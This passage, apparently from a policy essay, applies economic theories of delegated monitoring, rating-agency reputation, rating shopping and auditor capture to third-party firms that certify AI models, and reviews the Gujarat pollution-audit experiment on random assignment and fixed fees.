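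This saving is three times the $30,000 that pooled pay saves under the best conditions. But an independent evaluator would prefer to wait for a competitor to do the common work. The competitor could sell its findings, in principle for up to $120,000 a copy. Bhattacharya and colleagues name two obstacles to such markets. A buyer may not believe that the seller did the work properly, which is the credibility problem in Ramakrishnan and Thakor. The seller may also be unable to collect the full value of its findings, for instance because the first buyer passes them on. So four evaluators can easily end up each paying for the same work.

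Evaluators' incentive to share findings depends on their contract. Suppose the common findings add 0.6 points to every score, and the specific work adds 0.4 points to only one. Suppose also that one evaluator has done the common work, and the other three have budgeted only for the specific work, relying on the first to share its findings.

Under the relative contract above, handing over the findings would cost the evaluator $90,000, because each competitor's score would rise by 0.6 points at $50,000 a point, so it would do better to keep them to itself. Itoh mentions a harsher version of the problem, studied by the economist Edward Lazear, in which workers in a tournament have a reason to sabotage one another. Lazear found that a smaller gap between the winner's and the loser's pay may then be preferable.

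Pooled pay has the opposite effect. An evaluator in an equal pool of four gets $50,000 for every point that any member scores. If it does the common work, which everybody uses, and shares it, the four scores rise by a total of 2.4 points and it earns $120,000. This just covers the cost, so the evaluator would do the work even if no other member could see its effort. The specific work, which only one assessment needs, costs $80,000 and earns the evaluator only $20,000, so without mutual observation the evaluator has no financial reason to do it.

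A small change to individual contracts can preserve both. Users still pay each evaluator $200,000 for each point of its own score, and add $20,000 for each point scored by each of the other three. The specific work still covers its cost. An evaluator that shares the common findings earns an extra $36,000, enough to pay for writing them up. Because its pay now depends slightly on the others' luck, its premium rises from $40,000 to $41,200. The additional $1,200 secures a saving of $90,000 per assessment, and nobody has to observe anyone's effort. These numbers are invented, but they suggest how shared information could justify a group where shared risk could not.

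Itoh finds a further reason for making agents jointly responsible. When one agent helps with another's task, the agent who gets the help works less hard on it. But if each additional bit of effort is harder for an agent than the last, as with monotonous tasks, the employer can motivate two moderate efforts for less money than one large one. Joint responsibility can then be best despite the free riding. This is more likely when the agents are less risk-averse and their tasks are similar in difficulty and in how well the results can be measured. Like side agreements, joint responsibility benefits the employer only if the correlation between the results is below a threshold.

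Information sharing affects that correlation. If four evaluators rely on the same test environment, a flaw in it will distort all four reports. Suppose that sharing the common work raises the correlation of their errors from 0 to 0.6. Even with mutual observation, the premium under pooled pay rises from $10,000 to $28,000. The group still needs much less money:

- a lone evaluator needs $240,000 per assessment;
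- a member of a pool that shares only risk needs $210,000;
- a member of a pool that shares both risk and common work needs $138,000.

But the risk premium measures only how much the evaluators dislike the arrangement. It leaves out the harm to hospitals, patients and insurers if the shared environment misses a dangerous fault and four models are wrongly certified at the same time. The evaluator that does the common work also has more influence than the others, because if it skimps, the other three will unknowingly produce bad reports even if they are careful.

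### One evaluator with many assessments

Douglas Diamond published another theory of financial intermediaries in 1984, in which diversification does solve the incentive problem. His intermediary monitors borrowers on behalf of many small investors, who cannot tell whether it has done so. Users of a certificate face the same difficulty, which economists call the problem of monitoring the monitor.

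Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, gives a simplified version with numbers. A borrower needs $1 million from 10,000 investors, who have $100 each and want an average return of 5%. The project will be worth $1.4 million with 80% probability and $1 million otherwise, but only the borrower will see which. If the investors took a share of the profits, the borrower would report none. Without monitoring, their best option is to demand a fixed payment of $1,312,500 and liquidate the project if the borrower does not pay. Liquidation leaves nothing for anyone, so this contract destroys $1 million one time in five, an average loss of $200,000.

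A monitor could avoid that loss by checking what the project is worth and accepting a lower payment when the borrower cannot afford the full one. Monitoring costs $200. If all 10,000 investors did it themselves, they would spend $2 million, twice the size of the loan. Delegating the job to one monitor is worthwhile if

K + D ≤ min(S, mK),

where K is the cost of monitoring once, m is the number of investors, S is the saving from monitoring, and D is the cost of making sure that the monitor does its job. Here K is $200, mK is $2 million and S is $200,000, so everything depends on D.

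Diamond's monitor is a bank that owes its depositors a fixed sum and is liquidated if it cannot pay. The banker keeps whatever is left over and so has a reason to monitor. If the bank makes only one loan, the arrangement achieves nothing. The bank must promise its depositors $1,312,500, and it fails whenever the project does badly, so D is $200,000.

D falls quickly if the bank makes several loans and the projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose each borrower owes the bank $1.19 million and pays $1 million if the project does badly. With two loans, the bank can promise its depositors $2,187,500 and will fail only if both projects do badly, which happens 4% of the time. D falls to $40,000 per loan. With ten loans on the same terms, the bank fails less than once in 10,000 times, and D is below $100. Depositors can then leave the monitoring to the bank and almost never lose money as a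 result. Diamond points out that the banker still has to earn some profit, because a banker with nothing to lose would not spend even $200 on monitoring.

Pooling failed in the earlier example because it combined the results of four evaluators who each chose their own effort. Diamond's banker makes every monitoring decision and bears all the results, so he has nobody to free ride on. Adding loans only makes the bank's overall result better evidence of the banker's effort.

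The same logic could help users who deal with an evaluator that cannot pay a penalty. The bonus contract cost them $9.9 million on average for $200,000 of work that lowered the chance of a failure from 3% to 1%. Suppose one evaluator assesses 100 such products, whose failures are independent. Users promise it $37 million if no more than one of the 100 fails, and nothing otherwise. If it works carefully on all of them, it has a 74% chance of getting the money and receives $27.2 million on average, or $272,000 per assessment. If it skimps on all of them, its chance falls to 19%, and its average payment falls by slightly more than it saves on work. Skimping on only some of them would also leave it worse off.

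This is a large improvement, but it depends on conditions that may not hold. Users must be able to trace every failure to the assessment. Failures must also be independent, since one shared cause could ruin a careful evaluator's record or leave a careless one's intact. Diamond's result requires either independent projects or a repayment that adjusts for shared shocks. The evaluator must also find $20 million to pay its staff before it knows whether it will be paid.

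Risk aversion is a more basic difficulty. A careful evaluator has a 26% chance of spending $20 million and getting nothing, and a risk-averse one would ask for well over $272,000 per assessment to accept that risk. Everyone in Diamond's 1984 model is risk-neutral, and Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that its basic structure fails if the people running the intermediary are risk-averse. The linear contract shows part of the reason. One evaluator that performs four assessments bears the full risk of all four and charges $160,000 for it, or $40,000 each, the same as four separate evaluators would charge. Dividing independent risks among several people makes each person safer, while adding more of them to one person's load does not, but each person who shares the risks then needs an incentive to work.

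An evaluator with 100 assessments would also have many employees, and its owner could not take their effort for granted. In a numerical example by Prescott and Townsend, a "lord" and a "serf" work as a group. The serf has no bargaining power, and the lord sees everything the serf does. The outsider who hires them fully insures the serf's results and ties the group's pay only to the lord's results. The lord still makes the serf work hard, because the serf's effort is no burden to the lord. The owner of an evaluation firm, by contrast, pays testers wages and saves money by cutting their hours, so users must tie the firm's pay to the testers' results as well.

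### What members of a group can agree among themselves

If evaluators can see one another's effort, users might ask each of them to report on its colleagues, then pay according to the reports and ignore the noisy later checks. Itoh acknowledges that, in theory, a well-designed scheme of this kind could secure full effort without exposing anyone to risk, which would eliminate the risk premium. But evaluators who can make private deals will agree on what to report, and Itoh finds that no scheme that withstands such collusion does better than letting the group organise its own work without asking for reports.

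Private deals do even more damage to relative pay. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator earns $200,000 from its own careful work but loses $150,000 because the other three are careful too. If all four agree to skimp, their scores fall together, and each loses only $50,000 in pay while saving $200,000 in costs, a net gain of $150,000. This agreement is hard to keep if they cannot see one another's effort, because any one of them could gain by working without the others knowing. Mutual observation makes the agreement enforceable, so it harms users who pay evaluators for outperforming one another, even though it helps users who pay a group for its combined results.

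Evaluators with pooled pay would not gain from this agreement. If all four members of a pool skimp, each loses $200,000 in pay and saves $200,000 in costs, so with a slightly higher reward they would all prefer to work. But if the members also do the later checks on one another, each gets $50,000 for every point by which it inflates a colleague's score, without doing any extra testing. Someone outside the pool therefore has to do these checks.

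In 1986, the French economist Jean Tirole analysed a related danger in organisations with an employer, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor and the worker share information that the employer lacks, and they can profit by manipulating it together. The employer therefore wants to prohibit side deals between them and may resort to rigid rules or stop listening to the supervisor. Evaluators who share findings are in a similar position, because they know about bad results that their colleagues have left out of reports.

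Evaluators in a pool may still hide bad results even if they can observe one another. Suppose one of five evaluators could keep $300,000 in future profit by hiding a bad result, but doing so would lead to an average of $180,000 in forfeits, split equally among the pool. Its own share would be $36,000. Its colleagues would bear the other $144,000, so they would have a reason to object if they could see what it had found. But the evaluator could pay them the $144,000 and still be $120,000 better off. If it paid them slightly more, all five would prefer the false certificate.

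## Theory of favourable reports: reputation, shopping and competition

An evaluator that has tested a model carefully may know that it is unsafe and certify it anyway. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, critics accused the rating agencies of deliberately overrating mortgage securities. The agencies replied that doing so would have put their reputation at too much risk. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines that reply with a formal model. Other economists, before and since, have studied when the fear of losing future business keeps an evaluator honest.

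### The reputation condition

Let G be the profit that an evaluator gains from one favourable report, p the chance that users later discover that the report was false, and V the value today of the future profit it would then lose. Honesty pays if

G ≤ pV.

Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $200,000 a year from its other clients. Its discount factor is 0.9, so it values a dollar of next year's profit at 90 cents today, a dollar from the year after at 81 cents, and so on. Its future profit is worth $1.8 million today. If users have a 5% chance of discovering a false certificate, and nobody hires the evaluator again once they do, issuing one costs it $90,000 on average. If a developer whose business is worth $500,000 in profit threatens to leave unless its model passes, the evaluator gains far more by certifying the model than it expects to lose.

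It would refuse if the chance of discovery were at least 28%, or if its other clients brought in at least $1.1 million a year. Delay weakens the deterrent, because the expected loss falls to about $73,000 if the evidence takes two years longer to arrive.

These figures also assume that discovery ends the business. That happened to Arthur Andersen after the scandal at the energy company Enron, which it audited, as Strausz (2004) recalls in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*. But according to *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the theory by Jeon and Lovo (2013), the large rating agencies remained very powerful after the crisis even though they had lost their reputation, which supports the view that they were partly selling a licence that financial regulations required. If users withdraw only half of an evaluator's business, the expected loss falls from $90,000 to $45,000.

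The condition has the same form as the penalty rule for skimping, with lost future profit in place of a fine. This gives reputation one advantage over a contract, because an evaluator with no savings can't pay a fine but can still lose future profit. But reputation doesn't deter an evaluator whose fees just cover its salaries, because such an evaluator has no future profit to lose.

Legal liability could add to what the evaluator stands to lose, but it does not always increase users' trust. In *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston model certifiers who compete for clients and sometimes make honest mistakes. When clients need a certificate almost regardless of its price, greater liability for certifiers reduces outsiders' trust. Greater liability for the clients' own misstatements increases it.

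### Cole and Cooley's defence of client payment

The condition does not specify who pays. A client-paid evaluator would not be tempted to report favourably if the client had to stay with it whatever it found. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation can keep client-paid ratings sound, and that the focus on who pays is largely a distraction.

In one model, an agency rates many firms in each period, and everyone learns the firms' true quality when the period ends. An agency that issues random ratings saves the cost of the work once, but nobody buys from it again. It has reason to do the work if its fee is at least the cost of a rating divided by the discount factor. If an assessment costs the agency $200,000 and the discount factor is 0.9, the fee must be at least about $222,000, a mark-up of about 11%. Competitors can't win business by charging less than this minimum,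 because buyers would realise that an agency with such a low fee has no reason to do the work.

Trust can also fail to develop. If nobody expects informed ratings, nobody will pay for them, so an agency has no future income to protect and no reason to work. Cole and Cooley's model allows both this outcome and one in which ratings are informed.

The mark-up is modest only because users are certain to discover shirking within one period. If they had only a 5% chance of noticing that an assessment was worthless, the same calculation would give a fee of about $644,000 for $200,000 of work. Discovery is certain in the model because a shirking agency gets many ratings wrong at once. If an evaluator instead does 99 honest assessments and shades the hundredth in favour of an important client, the result looks like an honest mistake.

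Cole and Cooley put more of the blame for the crisis on regulation. Many investors who could buy only highly rated securities also had government guarantees that encouraged them to take risks, so they welcomed inflated ratings, and agencies could sell more by providing them. Cole and Cooley also observe that the agencies seem to have lost their reputation only for mortgage securities, a market that then shrank rapidly, while they continued to rate ordinary bonds. In terms of the condition, V was small because the discovery of inflated ratings in one market did not put the rest of the business at risk. Their argument is a good reason to look beyond the payment model, but it also shows that reputation can easily fail.

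### When the risky work becomes the main work

Mathis and colleagues find that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. In a simplified example, half of all complex products deserve to pass, and the evaluator collects a fee only for those it passes. Passing every one would double this year's profit from them, but there is a 5% chance that users would find out and stop buying any of the evaluator's services. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra profit is worth the risk only if complex products bring in more than 45% of the evaluator's total profit.

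In the full model, some agencies are committed to telling the truth and others are opportunists that imitate them, and investors cannot tell them apart. Once complex products are a major source of income, there is always some probability that an opportunist will be too lax, and it inflates ratings with certainty when its reputation is good enough. A trusted agency can charge more for a high rating, so it also gains more from selling one it does not believe. An opportunist may therefore spend years building trust to exploit it later, so a long clean record is weaker evidence of honesty than it appears.

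*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) starts from the fact that issuers pay only for the ratings they choose to publish. No issuer wants to publish a bad rating, so an agency gets its fee only if it proposes a good one. In the paper's model, the agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. Some investors understand this and discount the ratings. Others take every rating at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money. The more investors take ratings at face value, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer, and the higher the fee.

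Bolton and colleagues expect more rating inflation in a boom, because investors check less and fewer defaults occur to expose false ratings. More accurate rating methods do not reliably reduce this inflation. They let an agency charge more for a good rating, which gives it more reason to inflate, but they also mean that a product it privately considers bad is more likely to fail, which makes a false rating riskier for the agency.

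An evaluator may also have one reputation among users and another among clients. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by the economist Sivan Frenkel in which issuers know the quality of their own projects, so they can see when an agency has been generous, but investors can't. Similarly, a developer that knows its own model has a serious weakness has evidence that an evaluator is lenient if the evaluator passes it, while the hospitals see only another certificate. The evaluator can therefore become known as lenient among developers without losing the hospitals' trust.

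### Side payments and the size of the evaluator

A client can also buy a favourable report secretly, which economists call capture. In Strausz's model, a producer and a certifier may sign a hidden contract under which the producer pays a bribe and gets the highest grade, and the certifier saves the cost of testing. The bribe can take forms other than cash, such as the lucrative additional work that Andersen allegedly received from Enron. Strausz assumes that a dollar the producer spends on such indirect payments may be worth less than a dollar to the certifier. In the model, consumers learn the product's true quality after using it and never again trust a certifier that lied.

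He finds that honest certification may require a higher fee than a monopolist would otherwise choose. When the fee rises, more producers of decent quality go without a certificate. The average uncertified product therefore improves and sells for more, so a producer gains less by buying a false top grade. This effect is small in his formula. If testing is free and bribes reach the certifier in full, the ordinary monopoly fee sustains honest certification at discount factors of at least 0.857, and the fee that best supports honesty lowers that threshold only to 0.854.

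The effect of market size is larger. In a market worth $2 million a year in profit, a single evaluator with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% chance of discovery expects to lose $900,000 in future profit if it accepts a bribe, so it would turn down $500,000. If two evaluators divide the market equally, each expects to lose only $450,000, and either would accept the same bribe. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, because the lowest fee that can keep a certifier honest works only if one certifier serves everyone.

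The same reasoning can explain why producers use outside certifiers. If ten producers take turns selling a product, each has to wait ten periods between sales, and consumers can believe a producer's own claims only if the discount factor is at least 0.96. A certifier that serves all ten needs a discount factor of only about 0.854 under the assumptions above, because it collects future profits from every producer but can sell a false grade to only one at a time.

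Strausz uses this argument to criticise the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that separated auditing from consulting after Enron's collapse. An honest auditor could expect to keep earning consulting profits, so the separation might have made capture more tempting. But consulting contracts are also a convenient way to pay bribes, and his model implies that honesty is easier to sustain when bribes are harder to pay. Which effect is larger depends on whether an auditor would lose its consulting work for giving an undeservedly favourable report or for refusing to give one.

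### What an honest evaluator chooses to reveal

An evaluator that never lies can still leave users poorly informed if it decides how much to publish. In 1999, the economist Alessandro Lizzeri analysed certifiers that discover a seller's quality and commit in advance to a rule about what they will reveal. He found that in many settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

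Suppose products are worth between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and the certifier approves every product submitted. If buyers treat uncertified products as worthless, every seller needs a certificate. Buyers then pay $50, the average value, for any certified product, and the certifier can charge sellers nearly all of it. The certificates are accurate but give buyers no information about which products are worth more. Jeon and Lovo describe an outcome of this kind as the only equilibrium of Lizzeri's monopoly model.

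Lizzeri shows that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. A seller with a $90 product loses heavily by being grouped with the rest, and would prefer a rival certifier that published exact values for a small fee. Once the best sellers switch, the average value of the remaining products falls, so the next best sellers have a reason to switch too.

Later work complicates the monopoly result. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) distinguishes between drawing out what the seller already knows and collecting new data about the product. Among the efficient arrangements, the most profitable for a monopoly certifier draws out as much of the seller's knowledge as possible but restricts the new data. For a developer's model, this might mean a thorough report on the weaknesses the developer already knew about and too little new testing.

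A vague certificate gives users less detail but is not always worse for them, because it may be more honest. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, find that less precise disclosure can protect a certifier from capture by limiting the bribes that clients could offer. In the example above, a false report of an exact value lets a worthless product sell for $100. If the certificate stated only that the value was above $50, buyers would pay $75, and the seller could not afford as large a bribe.

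### Shopping among several reports

Lizzeri's certifiers decide what to publish, but in credit ratings the issuer has often made that decision. Issuers could easily shop for ratings because, according to testimony to the US Congress cited by Jeon and Lovo, an agency received one fee for indicating the likely rating and a second for delivering it if the issuer still wanted it.

Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model, in which issuers pick the most generous of several honest ratings, also explains why shopping matters more for complex assets. Agencies make larger errors about these assets, and the more their ratings differ, the further the highest lies above the average. Suppose a product deserves a safety score of 70 and three honest evaluators make independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of their scores averages about 74 if the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, and about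 83 if it is 15. Shopping therefore does the most damage with products that nobody yet knows how to assess well, which are also the products users most need help with.

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, note that the bias would disappear if the issuer or the agency had to disclose every indicative rating, because users could then average the scores themselves. Even without disclosure, a user who knew how many evaluators the client had approached could subtract a suitable amount from the reported score, but usually only the client knows that number.

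Bolton and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, that one agency can be better than two. When two honest agencies disagree, the issuer publishes the good rating and hides the bad one. It then sets a high price that trusting investors pay and better-informed investors refuse. With only one agency, an issuer that receives a bad rating has no good one to publish instead.

This result requires enough trusting investors, because shopping doesn't fool those who expect it. It also assumes that agencies are equally honest whether there are one or two of them. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings. In some cases two are honest when one would not be, because a second good rating adds little to the price, so each agency earns a smaller fee and has less to gain from lying. However, that advantage disappears in a two-period version where an agency caught lying loses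 later profits. Smaller fees then reduce the gain from lying and the future loss in the same proportion, so one agency and two agencies lie under the same conditions.

### How competition changes the temptation to lie

Additional evaluators strengthen the incentive to lie by changing both sides of the reputation condition. A sole evaluator may lose very little by refusing to give a favourable report, because the developer cannot threaten to leave. Once there are alternatives, G includes all the business that the developer might move. Competition also reduces V by lowering fees and dividing the market.

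Users can punish a dishonest evaluator only if they have another one to rely on. If an insurer requires a certificate that only one evaluator supplies, it may keep accepting that evaluator's reports after a scandal. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that competition makes agencies care about their reputation relative to one another, but also lowers fees, which weakens the incentive to protect that reputation. Jeon and Lovo conclude that it is unclear in theory whether more competition benefits society.

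In Jeon and Lovo's model, a new rating agency has a limited time to show that it is more accurate than the established one. If it truthfully reports that a project is bad, nobody finances the project, so the report can't be proved right. The need to establish itself quickly therefore stops the new agency from reporting truthfully, and investors, who realise this, learn little from its ratings.

### Whether more reports make users safer

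Suppose each evaluator wrongly passes 10% of unsafe products and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and a client can consult five of them. The table compares different rules for using the five reports. In the "half shared" column, a single random draw determines whether all five evaluators err half the time, and each evaluator has an independent draw otherwise.

| Rule | Unsafe product passes, independent errors | Unsafe product passes, half shared errors | Unsafe product passes, identical errors | Safe product fails, independent errors |
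|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Client needs any one pass of five | 41% | 25% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Users see all five and follow the majority | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% | 0.9% |
| All five must pass it | 0.001% | 5% | 10% | 41% |

If each evaluator wrongly passes 10% of unsafe products and their errors are independent, five evaluators let through 41% of unsafe products when a client can shop for a single approval, but only one in 100,000 when all five must approve. Adding evaluators widens the gap. With 20, a client that shops gets an unsafe product passed 88% of the time.

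Requiring five passes rejects 41% of safe products. Hospitals may accept that if an unsafe model could kill patients and they have other products to choose from, but not if the requirement keeps most useful models off the market. Following the majority avoids most wrong rejections and most wrong approvals, as long as users see every report.

Shopping also misleads users about how reliable a certificate is. If half of all products are safe, a pass from a single evaluator means that the product is safe with 90% probability. If the client could have approached five evaluators and published one pass, the probability is only 71%. A hospital that knows about the other four possible evaluators will lower its confidence, but one that doesn't will be too confident, even though every evaluator was honest.

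The rule also determines how hard it is to buy a certificate. A client needs only one evaluator willing to take a bribe if it can choose any one report, but if it needs all five to be favourable, it must bribe every evaluator that would otherwise fail its product.

If all five evaluators make the same mistakes, shopping among them and requiring all five to pass a product both let through 10% of unsafe products, the same as a single evaluator. If half of their errors are shared, requiring five passes reduces the rate only to 5%. Evaluators may share errors because they rely on information from the same client and because they use the same test attacks.

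Evaluators can also produce identical reports from independent evidence. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by the economist Beatriz Mariano in which an agency wants to appear well informed. When most people already expect a project to succeed, the agency ignores its own evidence and issues the rating most likely to match the outcome. Suppose 97% of models are safe and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. A model that fails the test is still safe with 78% probability, so an evaluator that wants to be proved right will pass it. Five evaluators that all do this will issue five passes even if the model fails all five of their independent tests, although those failures together would make it more than 99.9% certain that the model is unsafe. Users would need to see the test results themselves, because the verdicts don't reflect them.

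Adding evaluators can therefore raise or lower the risk to users, depending on who chooses among their reports. Rules about selection and disclosure matter more than the number of evaluators. Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies serve investors best if the issuer must buy both ratings and pay for them before the agencies rate the product, and the agencies must publish the results. Under these rules, the agencies have nothing to gain by inflating a rating, and the issuer cannot hide a bad one.

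Even under this arrangement, an issuer may learn an agency's likely opinion in informal conversations before hiring it, and repeated dealings can again tempt the agency to please the issuer. In 2008, the three main agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge upfront fees for their initial analysis. Bolton and colleagues point out that this agreement left issuers free to shop. They also warn that upfront fees may encourage agencies to skimp on analysis, so they recommend outside oversight of the agencies' methods as well.

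## Experiments that changed who selects and pays the evaluator

If the theory is right, reports should improve when the client no longer picks the evaluator, when the fee doesn't depend on the findings, and when somebody repeats part of the work. Four economists tested all three changes at once on working auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

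### The audits that Gujarat's factories bought

In 1995, farmers took Gujarat's state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, one of the experiment's funders. The Gujarat High Court then ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

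The regulators, auditors and plant managers who spoke to Duflo and colleagues all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Plants that reported a payment had spent about $480 on average, at 50 rupees to the dollar, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $800. Some people said that a report could be bought for as little as $200. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings, and any who had already agreed on the result with the client had no reason to pay a laboratory.

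### Four changes in one package

The sample consisted of 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of $900 from a central pool of money raised for the study, and nothing from the plant.
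- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to back-check a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year only, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average was still $900.

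The central pool was only the account that the fees came from, not a system of pooled pay. The second-year bonuses were a form of relative pay. None of the experiments described here, in Gujarat or in the laboratory, tests pooled pay among evaluators.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The auditors did not expect these visits, and the regulator never saw the results.

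### What the auditors reported

The limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit. They put 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checkers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The back-checkers also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please the client would have reported those low readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a plausible number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. If so, auditors reported false numbers to save money as well as to please clients.

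The reform removed most of the gap between the auditors and the back-checkers. The table covers all the air and water pollutants in the comparison, using figures calculated from the published estimates:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

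False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, but auditors under the reformed system still put 39% of plants in the suspicious band for suspended particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The result can't easily be explained by better auditors volunteering for the reformed system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the reformed system. That comparison doesn't adjust for how much the plants actually polluted. One that does, using the much smaller set of readings with a matching back-check, points in the same direction but is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

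About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit, so honest auditors could not help at those plants. The reform did not significantly change that share.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution at the plants. Plants under the reformed system polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less (standard error 0.10). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction, but the journal article does not give that figure.

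The average reduction in pollution combines a fall of 0.30 standard deviations in water pollution with a small change in air pollution that could easily have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system also contributed to the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated average reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also have been due to chance.

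Nearly all of the reduction seems to have come from the dirtiest fifth of the distribution, probably because the regulator rarely acted on smaller violations. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. A plant that was 20% over therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its pollution was reported accurately.

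Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out part of what the plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which part did the work

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't say how much each contributed. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have tested each part separately and obtained meaningful estimates. They also expected some parts to fail alone:

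- With higher fees but no back-checks, an auditor could pocket the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant.
- With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor would still gain from being known as lenient, because plants would still do the hiring.
- With random assignment but no fixed fee, the price might not cover the cost of taking the readings.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Auditors at reformed plants reported higher pollution than other auditors from the beginning, so the first three parts had some effect without it. The readings they reported then fell gradually over the first year, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump under the ordinary system.

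This suggests that the bonus helped, but it is weaker evidence than the main result. Every reformed plant moved to the new pay at once, so no group in the second year had the other three parts without the bonus. The researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of each year, and more firms took part in the second. Some plants therefore got a new auditor at the same time as the new pay scheme, and the timing cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

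The bonus was also too small to explain the careful work by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant, taking samples and analysing them added about $520 to the cost of an audit. The least accurate auditors were paid only $350 less than the most accurate. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would therefore have skipped the tests and accepted the lower fee. Fear of losing future work may have made up the difference, although nobody had announced such a sanction. Some auditors may also have been willing to do the job properly once the fee covered it and the plant had no say in their pay.

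There is slight evidence that back-checks improve accuracy on their own. After an audit firm had a recent back-check at a plant under the ordinary system, its reports on such plants became more accurate, presumably because the firm realised that someone might check those plants too.

These back-checks were unusually informative because a second team could go to the same chimney or drain, use the same equipment, and compare its reading with the same fixed limit. A plant's pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor will sometimes disagree with the back-checker, but these differences tend to cancel out over many readings. When an evaluation requires judgement, two honest evaluators may disagree for reasons that don't cancel out.

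False reporting was also exceptionally common before the reform, when clients could buy a report for less than the cost of the measurements. The same reform would probably achieve less in a market with fewer invented numbers. Duflo and colleagues add that drawing a new auditor every year could be wasteful where evaluators need a long time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing, and they suggest longer assignments there. They did not measure what happens after two years, by which time auditors or plants might have learned to collude with the back-checkers.

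### What governments adopted

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms also needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. Software now randomly assigns auditors to plants across Gujarat, and the plants still pay them, but at a fixed rate. The regulator left out the on-site back-checks. As of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were reading the audit reports instead, and a former official said the regulator had adopted only the practical suggestions.

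This package is weaker than the one in the experiment, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and little chance of a back-check can still skimp on the work. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures for how accurate the audits have been since 2015, so the experiment's 80% reduction in false reports may not hold for the statewide scheme.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the scheme but changed nothing. Neither state had a system of third-party auditors, and as of 2019 both required plants only to certify their own compliance once a year.

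India has since written random assignment into national law. In August 2025, its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, under which the assignment of auditors to projects "shall be done by a random assignment method". The rules leave the fees to be set in guidelines. Two other clauses refer to audits that the project's owner assigns to the auditor, so it is unclear how much of the work will be assigned randomly.

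### Separating the choice from the payment

In the Gujarat experiment, plants simultaneously lost the power to choose their auditor and the responsibility for paying it. Researchers can more easily change selection and payment separately in a laboratory, where they also know exactly what the auditor saw before writing its report.

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* describes an experiment based on the audits that companies commission to find out how their suppliers treat workers and communities. Participants acting as auditors received imperfect information about a supplier and earned real money. They were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially when the information suggested bad practices. Being paid by a supplier that had not chosen them did not make them more lenient.

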